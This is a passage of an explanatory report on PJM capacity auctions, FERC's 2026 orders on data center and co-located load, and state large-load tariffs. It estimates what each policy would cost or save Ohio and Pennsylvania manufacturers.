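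PJM also dropped its plan to leave new data center demand out of the 2029/30 capacity auction after FERC's rejection, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026). Under that plan, PJM would not have needed to buy capacity for customers whose power it could cut in a shortage.

The savings could have been large. PJM's forecast for 2028/29 included about 16,400 MW of new data center load. If PJM removed that much from the 2029/30 forecast and secured as much capacity as in July, it would have almost 4% more than it needed. On the demand curve used in July, that surplus would bring the price down to the floor.

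| 2029/30 price | Per megawatt-day | Annual charge for a peak load share of 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| At the cap | $337.83 | $113,800 |
| At the floor | $181.91 | $61,300 |
| Difference | $155.92 | $52,500 |

A factory the size of Belden Brick, with a peak load share of about 1.6 MW, would save about $84,000 a year. Existing factories would also be less likely to lose power in a shortage, because PJM would cut off the new data centers first. But the plan applied to large loads in general, so a new steel mill that did not bring its own supply might have been among the first to lose power.

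### Separate supply for data centers

The market monitor wants data centers either to bring their own new power plants or to have PJM buy capacity for them separately. Unlike connect and manage, either option would give data centers the same reliability as other customers, but they would pay for the supply needed to provide it. The effect on factories would be similar, because the regular auction would no longer cover data center demand.

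Factories would save little if data centers could meet their obligation with existing plants, because the regular auction would lose that supply. PJM would also need a plan for data centers that open before their new power plants do.

#### The dispute over the December auction

In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone the auction for 2029/30 until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

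PJM's board refused on 25 November, arguing that only FERC could postpone the auction and that such a late change would disrupt the market. Two days later, the advocates for Ohio, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Delaware and Illinois filed a complaint with FERC, asking it to act by 8 December, the day before bidding was due to open.

Liu reports that FERC instead gave the parties until 17 December to respond, two days after bidding was due to close. FERC had not ruled on the delay by 4 December. Unless it steps in, PJM will hold the auction with data centers in the forecast.

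The timing matters because legal precedent makes it hard to rerun an auction or order refunds once the results are out. PJM replied that every forecast is uncertain and that the advocates had not shown that this one was unreliable enough to justify a delay. It also pointed to the price cap, Focal News reports.

The advocates answer that the cap limits the price but not how much capacity PJM buys. This argument is weak while supply is short, because PJM already buys almost all the capacity offered below the cap, so a higher forecast adds little to what it buys. Their stronger argument is that the price could fall well below the cap without data centers. The monitor estimates that data centers will add $5 billion to $10 billion to this auction's cost. Multiplying the gap between the cap and the floor by the capacity PJM bought in July gives about $7.9 billion, near the middle of that range.

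A delay would also make factories wait longer to learn what they will pay from June 2029, and suppliers offering fixed-price contracts for that period would probably charge more to cover the uncertainty. For a factory that could save $52,500 per megawatt, the wait would be worthwhile if FERC then ordered PJM to change the forecast, but the factory would gain nothing if the auction went ahead unchanged.

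### PJM's long-term options

In May 2026 PJM published a white paper with three options for redesigning its markets. It did not recommend any one of them and may combine parts of all three. *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the problem PJM wants to solve as a "credibility trap". High prices should attract new power plants, but they also lead governments to impose price caps, and developers hold back because they expect those caps.

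The first option is for suppliers or PJM to cover most demand with long-term commitments. This would make factories' costs steadier, but factories would benefit less if prices fell. If a supplier locked in $400 per megawatt-day and the auction price later dropped to $182, a factory with a peak load share of 1 MW would pay about $73,500 a year more than at the auction price. Factories' costs also depend heavily on whether old plants get the same price as new ones, which the Ohio Energy Group's split-market proposal is meant to prevent.

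PJM's second option is to offer different levels of reliability. Connect and manage was the first attempt at this, so FERC's October decision makes this option harder. A factory that kept full service could pay less if data centers accepted power cuts. If every customer had the choice, a steel mill that can delay a batch might accept cuts in return for a lower charge, but a glass furnace could not.

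The third option would move some of power plants' revenue from the capacity market to the energy market, where prices would rise more when supply is tight. This could raise costs for factories that run around the clock. In the first seven months of 2026, capacity cost the average customer about $19 per megawatt-hour but a factory with a steady load only about $11. If half of capacity costs moved into energy prices and were spread evenly over every hour, the factory's costs would rise by about $4 per megawatt-hour, or $36,000 a year for a steady 1 MW load. In practice, prices would rise most in the few hours when supply is tightest, so a factory that could stop during those hours might save money overall.

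PJM expected to discuss these questions with its members through 2026. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, has called that process "slow where it must be fast". None of the three options will affect factories' bills soon.

### The White House pledge

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called on PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. This auction became the backstop procurement. In March, the White House released its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to have large electricity users pay for the power plants and grid equipment needed to serve them.

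The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) sets out what the administration wants from that purchase. Large users could build, bring or buy new capacity. PJM would use accurate demand data, and households and businesses would not subsidize large users. This is better for factories than the January agreement's promise to protect residential customers because it also covers businesses.

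The pledge does not change what any customer pays until PJM, FERC or a state writes it into a rate. It also leaves unclear how heavy industry would be treated, because a steel mill is both a business that needs protection and a large user that could have to pay for new power plants.

### Charging for power a factory generates itself

A factory with its own generator can often subtract the generator's output from its demand when its supplier or utility calculates grid charges, a practice called netting. Rules dating from 2004 set no limit on how much demand a site could net. In December 2025, FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found the rules unreasonable because PJM did not fully account for these sites in its planning and because the rules shifted costs to other customers. If a factory's generator fails, the grid may suddenly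 have to supply demand that the factory has not been paying for.

In June 2026 FERC approved a 50 MW limit on the demand each site can net (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). The limit does not depend on the size of the generator, so a site with a 70 MW generator can still net 50 MW. Onsite backup power does not count toward the limit.

Suppose a factory uses 80 MW around the clock and pays a cent per kilowatt-hour for transmission, which comes to about $87,600 a year for each megawatt. The table shows how the limit changes its transmission bill.

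| Generator output | Demand charged under the old rules | Demand charged under the new rules | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | $0 |
| 70 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW | $1.8 million |
| 80 MW | 0 MW | 30 MW | $2.6 million |
| 80 MW, exempt cogeneration | 0 MW | 0 MW | $0 |

Capacity charges could also rise by about $2.2 million a year at the 2026/27 price if the extra 20 MW in the second case also counted toward the factory's peak load share. The factory might recover some of that by selling the generator's capacity.

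Belden and Plaskolite are far below the limit, so the change does not threaten the savings they could expect from generating their own power. The factories at risk are mostly large chemical plants, refineries, paper mills and steelworks.

#### The exemptions

The most important exemption for manufacturers is for cogeneration, in which one plant produces both electricity and steam or heat. Utility Dive reported that PJM's original proposal would affect cogeneration at industrial sites. PJM wanted to let all cogeneration plants above 50 MW that already served their own sites stay under the old rules, along with some small renewable generators with the same federal status. FERC refused because PJM had not explained why these generators deserved different treatment from others.

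FERC exempted certain cogeneration plants if the factory's demand stops when the generator does. A paper mill might qualify if it cannot run without the generator's steam. A mill with a spare boiler probably would not, because its machines would keep running on grid power when the generator failed. A factory could therefore have to choose between the exemption and a backup that protects its production.

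PJM's plan also lets generators keep the old rules if they were covered by a contract signed by 18 December 2025, even if they were not yet running. The old rules apply until the contract ends, including any extensions it already allowed. The contract may be for building, fuelling or maintaining the generator, though PJM had not settled exactly which types qualify. A company that was only considering a generator by that date does not qualify.

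#### Paying for less service

A factory above the limit may have another way to save. FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to customers who agree to limit what they draw from the grid. The factory in the example could reserve 10 MW instead of paying for 30 MW if it installed equipment that stops it from drawing more than it reserved.

This would suit a factory that can shut down when its generator fails, but it would be risky for one with a glass furnace or an aluminum smelter. Customers would pay penalties for exceeding their limit and would lose the service after a second failure to follow PJM's instructions or a second equipment failure. PJM proposed to start offering these services in June 2029, but FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

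### FERC's large-load order

On the same day in June 2026, FERC ordered PJM to justify its rules for connecting large new users or explain how it would change them. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that meets all of these conditions:

- It has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site.
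- It connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts.
- It does not share its connection with a power plant under the separate rules for such sites.

FERC wants a standard process for applications and clearer information on the cost of grid upgrades. It also wants the supplier or other customer taking transmission service for a large load to sign a standard agreement to cover those costs. The payments would reduce what the transmission owner collects from everyone else. If a data center needed a $200 million upgrade and later closed, factories would be less likely to have to pay the remaining cost.

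This protection matters most where new demand is large compared with existing demand. FERC cites a forecast by AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, that it will add more than 6,300 MW of new load by 2032. That would nearly triple the utility's peak, so if even a small share of the upgrade costs went unpaid, it could be expensive for each existing customer.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association welcomed the order. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, argues in *FERC Action Reinforces Need to Reject Utility Wish Lists* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) that data centers should pay for any grid costs they create instead of passing them on to manufacturers. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states were less satisfied, telling FERC that the order fails to address who pays for upgrades to the wider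 network.

PJM responded in November with a plan to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A joint review could reduce the need for new lines if a power plant and a data center are close together. It could lower capacity prices only if it got power plants built sooner.

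The definition appears to exclude existing factories because it covers new customers. FERC also wrote that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. A new 100 MW steel mill would meet the definition and face the same terms as a data center. Those terms could protect the mill from other users' upgrade costs, but it would have to guarantee the cost of its own upgrades.

### State rules for large users

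State rules mainly determine who pays for local wires and substations. In Ohio and Pennsylvania they do not directly lower the capacity price, because PJM sets it for the whole region. They can still affect the price by discouraging speculative requests for power, as the fall in requests in AEP Ohio's territory suggests.

AEP Ohio's tariff, which state regulators approved in July 2025, applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the power demand they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Pennsylvania's model tariff has a higher threshold of 50 MW but is not limited to data centers. It is a template for utilities, so the payments a factory would have to guarantee depend on the tariff its utility adopts.

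| Customer | AEP Ohio's data center tariff | Pennsylvania's model tariff | FERC's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick plant, 1.6 MW | No | No | No |
| New steel mill, 100 MW | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing 40 MW plant that adds 15 MW | No | Depends on what counts toward the threshold | Probably not |
| New data center, 30 MW | Yes | No | No |
| New data center, 100 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |

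The wording matters for the expanding plant because its total demand rises to 55 MW, above Pennsylvania's threshold, but it adds only 15 MW. If a utility counts total demand, the whole plant could fall under terms written for new data centers, but if it counts only new demand, the plant stays exempt.

Minimum payments could also be harder on a steel mill than on a data center, because demand for steel rises and falls with the economy. If a mill signed up for 100 MW on terms like AEP Ohio's and its peak demand fell to 60 MW in a recession, it would still pay for 85 MW. At the transmission price used earlier, the 25 MW it did not use would cost about $2.2 million a year.

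#### Size or type of business?

A utility can easily check a size threshold by reading the customer's meter. The threshold also fits the reason for the rules, since a 100 MW mill may need the same lines and substations as a 100 MW data center. But it covers some factories and misses smaller data centers, which together can add as much demand as a large one. Developers can also try to stay below it, for example by splitting a 90 MW project into two 45 MW accounts. FERC's definition makes this harder by counting all connections at a single site, though a developer might still use two neighboring sites.

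A rule that applies only to data centers spares ordinary factories but needs a definition of a data center. A carmaker might run 30 MW of computers next to its assembly line, or a developer might put a small workshop on a data center campus and call the whole site industrial. Regulators would have to decide whether to classify a site by its main business, by its largest use of power or building by building. They would also need to show why the type of business matters to the cost of service, which is the central issue in the Ohio manufacturers' court challenge to AEP Ohio's tariff.

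Using both tests, as AEP Ohio does, protects the most factories but does not settle the legal question. Regulators could instead apply one size threshold to everyone and vary the terms by risk. An established mill that had used 90 MW for decades might post less collateral than a new company with no customers, regardless of what each makes. This would avoid arguments over what counts as a data center, but it would do little to help a new steel company.
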